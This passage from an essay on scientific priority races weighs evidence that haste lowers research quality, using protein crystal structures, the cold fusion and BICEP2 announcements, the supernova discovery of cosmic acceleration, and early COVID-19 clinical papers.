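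If selection favours laboratories that publish more, researchers' output should rise over time, a prediction that can be tested against real publication records. Smaldino and McElreath noted that young evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2005 had 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had 22. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) asked whether early-career researchers produce more or just share authorship of more papers. Leibel compared what successive cohorts published in their first ten years, using the records of more than 200,000 researchers at Western institutions in engineering and the natural and health sciences.

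Researchers who started in the early 2010s published 22 to 46 percent more papers each than those who started in the late 1990s, depending on the field. But the number of authors per paper rose by 39 to 62 percent. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, with the largest shares going to the first and last, the change in output per researcher ranged from a fall of 9 percent to a rise of 8 percent. Across different databases and methods of dividing the credit, the only clear trend was a decline in the life sciences.

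Leibel points out that Smaldino and McElreath's account assumes that researchers publish more over time and that they can do so only by taking less care over each paper. The new figures count against both assumptions. Individual output has barely changed, and researchers can lengthen their publication lists by joining more teams, without doing worse work. In the simulation, by contrast, a laboratory whose effort falls from 75 to 1 publishes nearly nine times as many papers.

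But the figures don't refute the model. Output would also be flat if care had already reached its lowest level before 1996, when Leibel's data begin. The evidence on statistical power fits that explanation, since power was already low in the 1960s and has not changed since. It fits equally well if the field was never careful and hasty methods never spread. Leibel also left out the social sciences, which supplied much of the evidence on low power.

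Leibel's data also don't measure how carefully anyone worked. Life science papers had more figures and far more supplementary material in 2013 than in the early 1990s, so a typical paper may now take more work. That would be the opposite of what Smaldino and McElreath predict, unless the extra work makes papers longer without making them more reliable.

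## Are contested protein structures worse?

Unlike most fields, structural biology has an agreed way to score the quality of work separately from its importance, which publication counts can't do. The Protein Data Bank scores every x-ray structure on the same measures, regardless of who solved it or where it was published, so researchers can check whether proteins that attract rival teams end up with worse structures.

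### Where a crystallographer can save time

To solve a protein's structure, a team first has to crystallize the protein from a concentrated solution. Nobody can reliably predict the right conditions, so the team tries one combination of temperature, acidity and additives after another. If the first usable crystals are small or uneven, the team can use them anyway or spend more months looking for conditions that produce larger, more regular ones, which give sharper data.

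The team then takes its crystals to a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense x-rays, and records the pattern of spots that the scattered rays make. It uses the spots to calculate a map of where the protein's electrons are, then fits a first model of the atoms into that map.

In the last stage, refinement, the crystallographer calculates the pattern her model would produce, compares it with the pattern she measured, adjusts the model and repeats. This takes an experienced person hours to weeks, depending on the protein, and she decides for herself when the fit is good enough.

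A hurried team can therefore settle for poor crystals or stop refining the model too soon. Poor crystals do more lasting damage. Anyone with the original data can improve a half-refined model at a computer, but refinement can't sharpen the blurred data from poor crystals, so someone has to grow new ones.

### Three measures of quality

Resolution is the smallest spacing that the x-ray data can reveal. Crystallographers measure it in angstroms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and smaller values are better. Below 1.5 Å, individual atoms can be distinguished and structures have almost no errors. Above 4 Å, the positions of individual atoms are meaningless, and only larger features such as coils and sheets are visible. Resolution depends heavily on the crystals.

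R-free measures how badly a model fits data that the crystallographer did not use to build it. She sets aside about a tenth of her measurements for this test and refines the model against the rest. This guards against overfitting, which means fitting the model to noise in the data. A perfect model would have an R-free of 0, and a random arrangement of atoms would score about 0.63. A low R-free is harder to reach when the data are blurrier. By one rule of thumb, it should be no higher than 0.20 at a resolution of 1.5 Å, and no higher than 0.25 at the blurrier resolution of 2 Å.

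Ramachandran outliers are amino acids, the links of the protein chain, whose bend angles in the model are rare in real proteins. A few are genuine, but most are mistakes. The measure is the percentage of amino acids that are outliers, so lower is better too.

Hill and Stein put the three measures on a common scale, with higher scores for better structures, and combined them into one quality index.

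The archive's software calculates or checks all three measures from the data and the model, so researchers can't simply report a better score than they earned. The archive has required these automatic checks before deposit since 2013, and in 2014 it ran them on all the structures it already held.

Crystallographers have some discretion over resolution, although Hill and Stein say that researchers cannot manipulate it at all. Read and Kleywegt (2009) point out in *Case-controlled structure validation* that investigators differ in how far out they collect data from a crystal, which affects the resolution they report. Investigators also disagree about what to do with floppy parts of a protein that barely show up in the map. A team that leaves these parts out avoids many Ramachandran outliers. The Structural Genomics Consortium, a publicly funded group that solves proteins for general use, left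 out nearly 10 percent of the chain on average, compared with 5 percent in similar structures from ordinary laboratories. Such habits inflate some groups' scores, though they aren't cheating.

### Important proteins get worse structures

Hill and Stein started with 128,876 x-ray structures deposited between 1971 and 2018. They kept only papers that reported a single structure, so that they could match each structure to its own citations, and only the first structure of each protein, because teams race to publish that one. They also dropped structures with missing scores, as well as membrane proteins, which are exceptionally hard to crystallize. This left 20,434 structures. Structural genomics groups had deposited about a fifth of these, and the results below come from the other 16,215, deposited by scientists in universities and industry.

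To test whether important proteins get worse structures, they needed to know how important each protein looked before anyone solved its structure. Actual citations also reflect the structure's quality, so they instead predicted three-year citations from facts known in advance, such as the protein's type, organism and gene, and how many papers had already been written about it. They used a statistical method called LASSO to select the useful facts from more than 4,000. Human proteins and heavily studied proteins tended to have higher predicted citations.

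They used this prediction to measure a project's potential. It explains only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, so it is a rough guide to what a crystallographer would have expected. They identified races from the archive's dates, as in *Scooped!*.

Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The chance of being in a race was about 6 percent for the low-potential proteins and 3.8 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, on work that otherwise took about 1.8 years. Those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

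The gap was similar on all three measures. In the original units, it was about a third of an angstrom in resolution and 0.03 in R-free.

Important proteins might just be bigger, and bigger proteins are harder to solve. Important proteins might also attract careless scientists. The table shows how the gap between high- and low-potential structures changes when the comparison accounts for these possibilities. The figures come from applying Hill and Stein's estimates to the same two percentiles.

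| Comparison allows for | Time saved | Quality lost (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Year of deposit | 2.4 months | 0.67 |
| Year and size of the molecule | 2.3 months | 0.61 |
| Year and senior scientist | 1.5 months | 0.49 |
| Year, size and senior scientist | 1.3 months | 0.45 |

Size explains little of the gap, although it strongly predicts quality in general. Differences between scientists explain more, but the same senior scientist still produces worse structures of important proteins than of minor ones. The time savings in the last two rows are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

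But size is only one part of difficulty. Flexible proteins are also hard to crystallize, and a protein may be famous partly because everyone who tried to solve it failed. In that case, its structure would be poor because the protein was difficult, not because anyone rushed. Hill and Stein reply that crystallographers have found no obvious link between a protein's family and the conditions it needs, and that a single amino acid can decide whether good crystals form. If difficulty is that hard to predict, it probably isn't correlated with a measure of potential built from facts known in advance. This makes the objection less likely but doesn't rule it out.

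### When there really was a rival

These results concern proteins that are likely to attract rivals. The result was different when Hill and Stein compared structures that were in a race with structures that were not. Teams in races finished about five months sooner, but their structures were only 0.018 standard deviations worse, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

Hill and Stein attribute this to their measure of competition. Teams hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not they have one. If two teams worry and hurry equally but only one turns out to have a rival, their structures should be equally good, so we can't learn the effect of worry by comparing them.

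A rough calculation supports this explanation. Races are rare even among important proteins, so whether a protein was in a race is a weak guide to how important it looked. The published estimates imply that raced proteins ranked only two or three percentiles higher in predicted citations than the others. That difference would lower quality by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error of the measured gap.

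The five months are harder to explain, because the same calculation predicts that teams would save less than a week. Selection probably explains part of the difference. The sample contains only the first structure of each protein to come out, so its raced structures come mostly from teams that won, and fast teams are more likely to win. Some teams may also have heard about their rival and sped up. If so, they saved time without measurably lowering the archive's quality scores for their structures, perhaps by writing the paper faster.

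The proteins most likely to be contested have worse structures, but there is no clear sign that having an actual rival makes a structure worse. The case against racing depends on the threat of a rival, which the archive doesn't record.

### How good a structure needs to be

A poor structure is often enough for a biologist to learn roughly what a protein does, but a chemist designing a drug to fit into a pocket on the protein's surface needs to know where the atoms are. Hill and Stein take their thresholds for drug design from a 2003 article by Amy Anderson, who suggested a resolution of 2.5 Å or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the university and industry structures in their sample miss the resolution threshold, and about 45 percent miss the R-free threshold.

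These scientists' structures have an average resolution of 2.2 Å. If that worsened by a third of an angstrom, it would pass the threshold.

To check whether the thresholds matter in practice, Hill and Stein used DrugBank, a database that links drugs to the proteins they act on. Proteins with better structures were the targets of more drugs, and the relationship bent near both thresholds. But drug development may also lead to better structures. Hill and Stein used the best structure available for each protein, including later attempts, and a company developing a drug has good reason to produce a better structure of its target. The pattern is consistent with the thresholds, but we can't infer from it how many drugs poor structures have delayed or prevented.

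Passing both thresholds also doesn't make a structure safe to use. *'All That Glitters Is Not Gold'* warns that even a high-resolution structure may not reliably show how a small molecule sits in a protein. Resolution and R-free describe the structure as a whole, so good values can hide a mistake in the one pocket the chemist cares about.

### The dispute over leading journals

Long before economists studied the question, crystallographers suspected that the most celebrated structures were among the worst. In *Quality of protein crystal structures*, Brown and Ramaswamy (2007) adjusted for resolution, protein size, novelty and date, and found a larger proportion of poor structures in general-science journals. Their ranking put *Cell*, *Science*, *Molecular Cell* and *Nature* at the bottom and the specialist *FEBS Journal* at the top.

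Competition was only one of the researchers' explanations. According to *The brass ring is tarnished* (2007), a blog post about the study, they mainly blamed the way leading journals use structures. A structure is often just one part of a larger paper, the reviewers may not be crystallographers, and there is little room for technical details. The post adds that editors and reviewers knowingly accept weaker data when the result is striking. Its example is Geoffrey Chang, who had recently retracted five papers because of an error in his own software. The post argues that the reported features of his structures should have raised serious questions before publication.

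Hill and Stein found that important proteins had worse structures even among papers in the same journal, so weak reviewing at leading journals can't be the whole explanation.

Read and Kleywegt also expected to find worse structures in leading journals, and meant the comparison to check that their method worked. They matched each structure from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and the *EMBO Journal* with one of similar resolution, size and date from another journal. The table gives the averages before and after matching.

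| | Leading journals | All other journals | Matched structures from other journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution (Å) | 2.36 | 2.12 | 2.36 |
| R-free | 0.259 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
| Amino acids at favoured angles | 93.1% | 95.5% | 93.8% |

Matching removed about two-thirds of the gap in R-free and slightly more of the gap in angles. Read and Kleywegt concluded that there was little evidence of lower quality in leading journals. They argued that Brown and Ramaswamy had wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between resolution and the other scores. The relationship is curved, so a straight line predicts unrealistically good scores for low-resolution structures, which leading journals publish more of.

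This objection matters because others have relied heavily on the earlier finding. *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* lists that finding first among eight lines of evidence, ordered by strength, that work in leading journals is no sounder than work elsewhere. The paper dismisses difficulty as an explanation because Brown and Ramaswamy had adjusted for it, but Read and Kleywegt dispute that adjustment.

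Matching on resolution creates a different problem, however, because it can hide damage done by rushing. A team in a hurry may settle for poor crystals, which worsen the resolution, and its structure is then compared only with others of equally poor resolution. Such a comparison tests how well crystallographers used the data they had, and by that measure structures in the leading journals are almost as good as the rest. Hill and Stein avoid this problem by treating resolution as part of quality.

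Some of the difference in resolution is surely due to the size of the molecules. The structures in leading journals were about 50% larger, and larger molecules tend to give blurrier data. We can't separate the effect of size from that of haste using Read and Kleywegt's figures. Hill and Stein's comparison is better suited to this, because their measure of potential is largely unrelated to size.

The two studies are therefore compatible. If haste explains the gap Hill and Stein found, Read and Kleywegt's results suggest that most of the harm comes from settling for poor crystals and relatively little from stopping refinement early.

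The gap between journals has since closed, at least for refinement. *On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB* (Brzezinski, Dauter and colleagues, 2020) scored 141,154 x-ray structures against earlier ones of similar resolution. Over the archive's history, the average structure beat about 59 percent of its predecessors. The average was 54 percent for *Nature*, 53 percent for *Science* and 49 percent for *Cell*, which put all three in the bottom fifth of 91 journals. But the clear link in 1999 between a journal's prominence and poor structures had disappeared by 2018. Quality had improved almost everywhere over the previous decade, and among journals that publish many structures, *Science* and *Nature* improved the most.

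A decline in racing probably doesn't explain the improvement, since structural biologists still greatly feared being scooped in 2019. Better software and the archive's automatic checks probably explain more of it. A crystallographer who must run her model through a program that lists its faults has less to gain by stopping early. But Brzezinski and colleagues compared structures only with others of similar resolution, so their results can't show whether hurried teams still settle for poor crystals. Hill and Stein's gap of 0.7 standard deviations is an average over structures deposited from 1993 to 2018, so it may hide a similar improvement.

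### The missing months

Hill and Stein used the archive's dates to measure the time from the day a team collected its x-ray data to the day it deposited the structure. This includes building and refining the model and writing the paper, but not growing the crystals, which is often the slowest stage.

The two and a half months that teams saved on important proteins are therefore not the full saving, and they can't explain the whole loss of quality, because resolution depends largely on crystals the team grew before the measured period began. Good crystals also make a model easier to build, so a team that spends an extra year on them may finish the measured stage sooner, and in principle the measured time could fall while the total time rises. Hill and Stein acknowledge this and put more weight on their quality results than on their timings.

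The sample also leaves out papers that report several structures, which account for most of the archive, so the results may not apply to larger projects.

In cryo-electron microscopy, scientists freeze molecules and photograph them with a beam of electrons, so they don't need crystals. Fewer than 5 percent of the structures deposited since 2015 in Hill and Stein's data used this method, but it has since become a standard way to study large molecules. A hurried team that uses it can't settle for poor crystals, though it can still collect too few images or stop refining too soon.

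By 2022, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins from their amino acid sequences. Competing teams can now all start from a good guess at a protein's structure, so being first to publish the structure alone is presumably worth less than it was. Experiments still matter for showing how a protein moves or binds to a drug. Hill and Stein's data end before this change, so the gap they measured may not be the same today.

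## Do discovery races cause premature announcements?

Crystallographers who hurry usually produce a less precise structure of a real protein, but hurried teams in other fields may announce something that doesn't exist. The best-known examples are cold fusion in 1989 and the 2014 claim that the BICEP2 telescope had detected gravitational waves from the early universe. Both times, scientists with rivals announced a spectacular result before anyone had done a check that would have undermined it. It is harder to establish that they announced early because of those rivals.

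### Cold fusion

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction. Because nuclei repel each other, fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. On March 23, 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium (a heavier form of hydrogen), using an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said the jar gave off more heat than chemistry could explain.

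Their rival was Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, who had seen no heat but claimed to have detected a few neutrons, another sign of fusion. Jones had read about the Utah work in September 1988, when the Department of Energy sent him Pons's grant proposal to review. The Utah chemists later suspected him of taking their ideas, but Jones maintained that his group had been working towards the same experiment since 1986.

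The two sides met on March 6, 1989. Krivit's *Timeline of the Early Conflict* (2015) quotes an account of the meeting from a book by the journalist Gary Taubes. Utah's president, Chase Peterson, asked Jones not to publish yet, because Pons and Fleischmann needed another 18 months, after which everyone could publish together. Jones refused. He was due to speak at a physics conference in early May, and Peterson feared that a public talk would cost Utah its patent rights. They agreed that both teams would send papers to *Nature* on March 24.

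Pons and Fleischmann instead sent a paper to a different journal on March 11, according to Encyclopedia.pub, and the university held its press conference the day before the joint submission was due. Jones then faxed his own paper to *Nature*.

If Taubes's account is right, the Utah team asked for 18 months but announced 17 days later. That is unusually direct evidence that a rival sped up an announcement. However, the account is second-hand, Krivit sides with Utah against Jones, and the participants disagree about what happened at the meeting. The motive is also less clear, because Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024) cites a sociologist who concluded that administrators staged the press conference to protect patent claims. Jones's talk would have been a deadline for the university's lawyers even if nobody had cared about scientific credit, so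 we can't attribute all of the haste to the priority rule.

#### What the Utah team had not checked

To claim extra heat, Pons and Fleischmann had to compare the heat leaving a cell with the electrical power entering it. Some of the power splits the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and the usual calculation for an open cell assumes that all of this gas escapes. If a cell takes in 4 watts, at 4 volts and 1 amp, splitting the water uses 1.53 watts and the other 2.47 watts leave as heat. If a third of the gas recombines inside the cell, it gives back about half a watt as heat, which the experimenter will mistake for a new source of energy.

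The obvious control for a cold fusion experiment is an identical cell filled with ordinary water. If that cell also seems to produce extra heat, deuterium fusion can't be the cause. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the official review for the Department of Energy, lists five groups that reported extra heat in papers, and only the Utah group had no controls. In April, Europhysics News (1989) called it regrettable that nobody had yet done comparable experiments with ordinary hydrogen, though it also considered simple error the least probable explanation.

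The radiation data were worse. Deuterium fusion that produces one watt of heat should also produce roughly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to set off a laboratory's alarms. Pons and Fleischmann reported a billion times fewer than their heat required, and even those were probably not real. They had inferred the neutrons from gamma rays that hydrogen in the surrounding water emits when it captures a neutron. According to the American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989), the peak they published was narrower than their detector could have produced and lacked a bump that scattered gamma rays should have made. They had also overestimated the number of neutrons by a factor of 40. The Energy Research Advisory Board concluded that the signal was an artifact of the apparatus.

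Chemists at Caltech started their own cells the morning after the press conference, working from a newspaper story. Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) reports that they ran an ordinary-water cell beside a heavy-water one that same day. They later built a copy of the Utah cell from press photographs, using Pons's finger for scale. Pons and Fleischmann had relied on gas bubbles to stir the liquid, but the Caltech group found that some parts of the copy were warmer than others. Small errors in temperature produced large errors in calculated heat. Working backwards from the Utah paper, they also found that its biggest heat outputs had been calculated rather than measured.

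On May 1, less than six weeks after the press conference, the Caltech group reported that it had failed to find fusion. At MIT, Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues (1990), in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma-Ray Emission Rates*, ran a matched pair of cells for ten days and also found no extra heat. By November, 13 groups had reported finding none. Other scientists from the University of Utah monitored the cells in Pons's own laboratory for 67 hours and detected no neutrons above the background level. Jones had made a much smaller claim, but experiments with more sensitive counters put the limit on neutrons well below what he had reported.

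The Energy Research Advisory Board did not say that it had disproved every claim, because supporters could always say that a cell had failed for unknown reasons. Another outside review found evidence of excess heat in the Utah experiments but no proof that fusion had caused it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*.

Another 18 months would have been ample time for the missing checks, since Caltech did most of them in six weeks. But it is far from certain that Pons and Fleischmann would have used the time to run controls. They had been working on the idea since 1984, and a control cell with ordinary water is easy to set up. Competition from Jones can explain why they announced in March, but not why they had no controls to show after more than four years.

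### Gravitational waves or dust

The cosmic microwave background is faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. Many cosmologists think the universe began with inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion that would have filled space with gravitational waves. Those waves would have left a swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the radiation's polarization (the direction in which it vibrates). Differences in density in the early universe could not have made such swirls directly, so B-modes about two degrees across on the sky would be strong evidence for inflation. The number r is the strength of these gravitational waves relative to the differences in density.

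Dust in our galaxy also gives off polarized radiation that can produce the same kind of swirls. Dust is brighter at higher frequencies, so astronomers can recognize it by observing at several frequencies. BICEP2, a small telescope at the South Pole, observed at only one, 150 gigahertz.

Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, list nine other experiments searching for the same signal as BICEP2 from the ground, balloons or space. One was the European satellite Planck. *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)* (2026) notes that Planck could have found the B-modes first if r was large enough. Planck had also measured polarization across the whole sky at seven frequencies, so its team held the best data on dust but had not yet released them.

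In March 2014 the BICEP2 team announced that it had found the swirls, with r at 0.20. The team calculated that the odds of seeing a signal that strong without gravitational waves were about 3 in a trillion, but the calculation left out dust. It ruled out only chance and random noise, which nobody seriously suspected by then because the team had tested its instrument exhaustively.

#### How the team estimated the dust

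Ade and colleagues had no map of polarized dust, so they used five models. At their standard settings, the models predicted only a fifth to a tenth of the signal. The most important setting was the fraction of the dust's radiation that is polarized, p, which nobody had measured in that patch of sky. For the model based on Planck's public data, the team gave the formula

r ≈ 0.20 − 13p².

The discovery depended on a number that the team had to guess. At the usual assumption of 5 percent, r falls only to 0.17, but at 10 percent it falls to 0.07, and at about 13 percent nothing is left to explain.

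The BICEP2 team had one piece of direct evidence against dust. An earlier telescope, BICEP1, had mapped the same patch of sky at 100 gigahertz, where dust should be fainter, and the swirls seemed to be there too. But the older map was noisy. When the team simulated skies in which dust caused the whole excess, 45 out of 500, or about one in eleven, looked less like dust than the real data, so the comparison was weak support for such a major claim.

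In a note at the end of the journal version of the BICEP2 paper, published in June, the team conceded that the dust signal might well be stronger than in any of their models. Planck had by then published measurements from other parts of the sky, where the polarized fraction of the dust emission was typically about 4 percent but ran as high as 20 percent. The fraction tended to be higher where there was less dust, and the BICEP2 team had chosen its patch because it had so little.

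The two teams then pooled their data. At 353 gigahertz, Planck's highest polarized frequency, the polarized signal comes mostly from dust, so the teams could measure how much of the BICEP2 pattern matched it and subtract that part. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) found strong evidence for dust and no significant evidence for gravitational waves. It replaced the claimed detection with an upper limit on r of 0.12 at 95 percent confidence.

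Nobody has detected the signal since. The usual upper limit is now 0.036, less than a fifth of the value announced in 2014. *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2026) still treats that limit as current, while *First constraints on causal sources of primordial gravitational waves* (2026) lowers it slightly to 0.033 by adding data from the South Pole Telescope.

#### Did the race matter?

The evidence of a race is weaker here than for cold fusion. Ade and colleagues name their rivals but do not say that the rivals affected when they published. They say that the lack of a polarized dust map was their main uncertainty about contamination and that Planck's next release would soon help, but they did not wait for it. It is reasonable to infer that they feared Planck would announce first, but they may simply have believed that dust was unlikely to matter. They had finished observing at the end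 of 2012 and spent more than a year on the analysis, which is not a reckless pace.

Waiting for the joint analysis would have taken another 11 months. The team could also have waited for its own new telescopes, the Keck Array, to observe at 100 gigahertz during 2014. But it could have avoided some of the damage without waiting. *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* (2014), an outside study from May, let the amount of dust vary instead of fixing it with models. Combined with Planck's existing results, the BICEP2 data then favoured no gravitational waves. The BICEP2 team could have made that choice in March, so lack of time was only part of the problem.

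The race may have done more harm by keeping the two teams from working together. Each had data that the other needed, but exchanging data would have meant sharing credit for the discovery.

### LK-99

Scientists can also race their own co-authors. In July 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure, which would let it carry electricity without loss. Two preprints appeared within a few hours of each other. The first had three authors. The second had six but left out one of the original three. Members of the second group said he had posted the first paper without their permission. Judging by the timing, they seem to have rushed out the second to avoid losing credit.

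Within weeks, other laboratories traced the sudden drop in resistance to copper sulfide, an impurity in the samples. They also tested purer crystals, a check the original group had skipped, and found that these were insulators. But the group had already made its claim in a Korean journal that April, so the race explains the timing of the preprints better than the mistake.

### The trouble with choosing failures

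People remember these cases because the claims were wrong, so the cases are poor evidence that racing causes errors. Suppose 100 teams announce major discoveries, 60 of them with a rival close behind, and one claim in ten is wrong whether or not there was a race. Six of the ten false claims will then come from races. Collected together, those six would seem to show that racing is dangerous, even though it did not affect the error rate.

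The bias is probably worse than this, because the most important problems attract the most rivals and the most publicity. An error about the origin of the universe is more likely to become famous than one about a minor mineral, so famous errors will tend to come from crowded fields.

Scientists also make such mistakes without a known rival. In the late 1920s, two German scientists, Paneth and Peters, reported that palladium had turned hydrogen into helium at room temperature, but they later acknowledged that the helium had come from the air. The Energy Research Advisory Board's account of the episode mentions no competitor.

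To learn whether racing raises the risk of a premature announcement, we would need to compare how often claims fail with and without a race. Nobody has counted this for major discoveries, and Hill and Stein's comparison of thousands of protein structures measures quality, not how often claims turn out to be false. But a famous race in cosmology succeeded, so racing doesn't always end badly.

### Two teams and an accelerating universe

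In the 1990s two teams tried to measure how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. They used Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can estimate, so one that looks fainter must be farther away. The Supernova Cosmology Project, made up mostly of physicists, began in 1988. The High-Z Supernova Search Team, made up mostly of astronomers, formed in 1994 to compete with it. Alexei Filippenko, the only person to belong to both, tells the story in *Einstein's Biggest Blunder?*.

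The older team's first estimate of the density of matter was far too high. In 1997, using seven supernovae, it published a figure of 0.94, give or take 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the density that makes space flat without any other form of energy. Cosmologists later settled on about 0.3. Filippenko had been wary of the result because the sample was small and the team had not corrected for dust, which dims supernovae. The team soon revised its estimate to 0.6 after adding a more distant supernova. The mistake caused no scandal, presumably because the margin of error was wide and the result was what theorists expected.

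Late in 1997 Adam Riess, a young researcher on the High-Z team, was analysing its 16 supernovae. Filippenko says Riess had to work quickly because the rival team was working on 42. In November the calculations implied that the universe contained a negative amount of matter, unless something was pushing it apart. Riess looked for programming and sign errors, and the team's leader, Brian Schmidt, repeated the analysis independently in Australia. Neither found a mistake, and the team began to hear that its rivals were getting strange results too.

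Both teams spoke at a press conference in January 1998. The High-Z team told its representative not to mention acceleration because Riess was still running checks. Saul Perlmutter, who led the other team, pointed out tentative evidence for it but added that the data were also consistent with no acceleration. The High-Z team spent another month on checks and then announced its result at a conference in February. It submitted its paper on March 13, according to APS News' *Correction Offered to Science and History of Cosmic Acceleration*.

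The rival team published almost identical conclusions the following year. Only two supernovae appeared in both samples, so the agreement was close to independent confirmation. At a meeting in May 1998, two-thirds of attendees had already said they were convinced, partly because two teams had reached the same answer. Members of both teams shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics, as Guralp notes in *The Evidence for the Accelerating Universe*.

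Filippenko believes the race made the work better as well as faster. A team would look bad if it overlooked a possible source of error that the other had considered, so both had a reason to be thorough. The models of priority races leave out this incentive, because their scientists lose credit for being late but not for being less careful than a rival.

The teams still argued about who had been first. According to Physics World's *Priority battles*, Robert Kirshner of the High-Z team wrote that a discovery should date from the submission of a refereed paper, not from reporters' accounts of preliminary remarks. That rule, under which his own team came first, would reduce the reward for announcing early. But it wouldn't have stopped Pons and Fleischmann, who submitted their paper 12 days before their press conference.

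### Why this race ended differently

Dust could have misled the supernova teams as it misled the BICEP2 team. But ordinary dust makes a star look redder as well as fainter, and in 1996 Riess and two colleagues had published a way to correct for it using images taken through several filters. The High-Z team could therefore test for dust, the main alternative explanation, with its own data, while the BICEP2 team needed a rival's data.

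The supernova teams were also measuring the same thing in much the same way, on different stars. If one had made a mistake, the other's results would probably have exposed it. The rivals in Utah couldn't check each other like this, because Pons and Fleischmann measured heat and Jones counted neutrons. The fusion rates their results implied differed by a factor of about a trillion. Each could take some comfort from the other's claim that fusion was happening, though at most one of them could be right about the rate.

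The supernova result was also unwelcome. Kirshner recalled thinking that "deep in our hearts, we know this can't be right", and people who doubt a result keep looking for the mistake. Pons and Fleischmann thought they had found the energy source they were looking for, and the BICEP2 team thought it had found the signal its telescope was built to detect. Scientists are more likely to stop checking when they get the answer they hoped for, whether or not they have a rival.

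Any of these differences could account for the outcomes, and there are too few cases to tell which one did. The supernova teams also turned out to be right; had they been wrong, they might now be a standard example of scientists who announced too soon. They announced before their papers had been refereed, and some critics suggested that an unusual kind of dust, with grains too large to redden starlight, might be dimming the supernovae. In 2000, two years after the announcement, the High-Z team's direct test for such dust used a single supernova and disfavoured it by a little more than two standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for BICEP2's evidence against dust.

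## What did haste do to COVID-19 research?

Thousands of researchers rushed to study COVID-19 in early 2020, producing a much larger sample of hurried research than a handful of famous mistakes. Reviewers have since scored hundreds of the resulting papers against papers on other subjects.

By June 10, 2020, the search platform Dimensions listed 50,632 articles on COVID-19, according to *Monitoring Information Flow on Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*. By the end of October there were more than 125,000, about a quarter of them preprints, according to *How the pandemic affected psychological research*.

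Journals handled COVID-19 papers unusually fast. Helliwell, Bolton and colleagues (2020), in *Global academic response to COVID‐19*, found that early papers on the disease took a median of five days from submission to acceptance, compared with 71.5 days for papers on MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease. *How COVID-19 Affected the Journal Impact Factor of High Impact Medical Journals* reports that *JAMA* published COVID-19 papers within 10 to 12 days of receiving them, and that *The Lancet* and *Nature* cut their review times by almost two-thirds.

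These figures measure how fast the journals worked. They don't show how long the scientists spent on a study before submitting it, which is the time they would cut if they feared being scooped.

### How early clinical papers compared with older ones

In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (2021), Jung, Di Santo and colleagues searched medical databases on May 14, 2020, and found 686 peer-reviewed clinical studies of the disease. More than half were case series, which describe a group of patients without a comparison group. Only six were randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and those six had a high risk of bias.

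For each COVID-19 paper, the team searched the same journal, starting with the issue from 12 months earlier, and took the first paper it found with the same study design. This produced 539 pairs. Without matching by journal, a large increase in papers published in weak journals could have looked like a general decline in quality.

Two reviewers then scored every paper on a standard checklist for its type of study. They used Murad and colleagues' five-point list for case series. They used the eight-point Newcastle–Ottawa Scale for cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, and case–control studies, which compare people who have a condition with people who don't. The checklists give points for things like selecting patients properly, measuring outcomes reliably and following patients for long enough. The last column of the table shows each gap divided by the typical spread of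 scores.

| Study design | Pairs | COVID-19 papers | Older papers | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case series (out of 5) | 277 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Cohort studies (out of 8) | 174 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Case–control studies (out of 8) | 32 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

The median time from submission to acceptance was 13 days for the COVID-19 papers and 110 days for the older ones.

Jung and colleagues also scored studies of diagnostic tests, using a checklist called QUADAS-2, but their figures are unreliable. They report a low risk of bias in 23 percent of the COVID-19 studies and 45 percent of the older ones. They count 12 low-risk studies among the 53 COVID-19 studies with a match but only 4 among all 63, which is impossible because the 63 include the 53.

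Much of the gap comes from one item, whether the researchers followed their patients for long enough. Among case series, 57 percent of the COVID-19 papers passed it, compared with 97 percent of the older papers. That item accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in case series and almost a third of the gap in cohort studies. Some of this shortfall arose because the disease was new, and nobody writing in March 2020 could have followed COVID-19 patients for a year. Haste probably contributed too, since many teams could have waited a few more weeks to see who recovered.

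The COVID-19 papers also did worse on items that had little to do with time. Among case series, 42 percent of the COVID-19 papers selected their patients adequately, compared with 62 percent of the older papers. Among the other studies, only 1.5 percent of the COVID-19 papers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed, compared with 11.5 percent of the older ones.

Jung and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't mean a study's result is wrong. The reviewers could presumably tell which papers were about COVID-19 and may have judged them more harshly.

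Case series and cohort studies accepted in under 13 days scored lower than those that took longer, but this may largely repeat the paper's main result rather than show that speed itself lowered quality. The comparison covers 256 cohort studies, and the whole sample contained only 199 on COVID-19, so it must include some of the older papers, which were accepted more slowly and scored higher.

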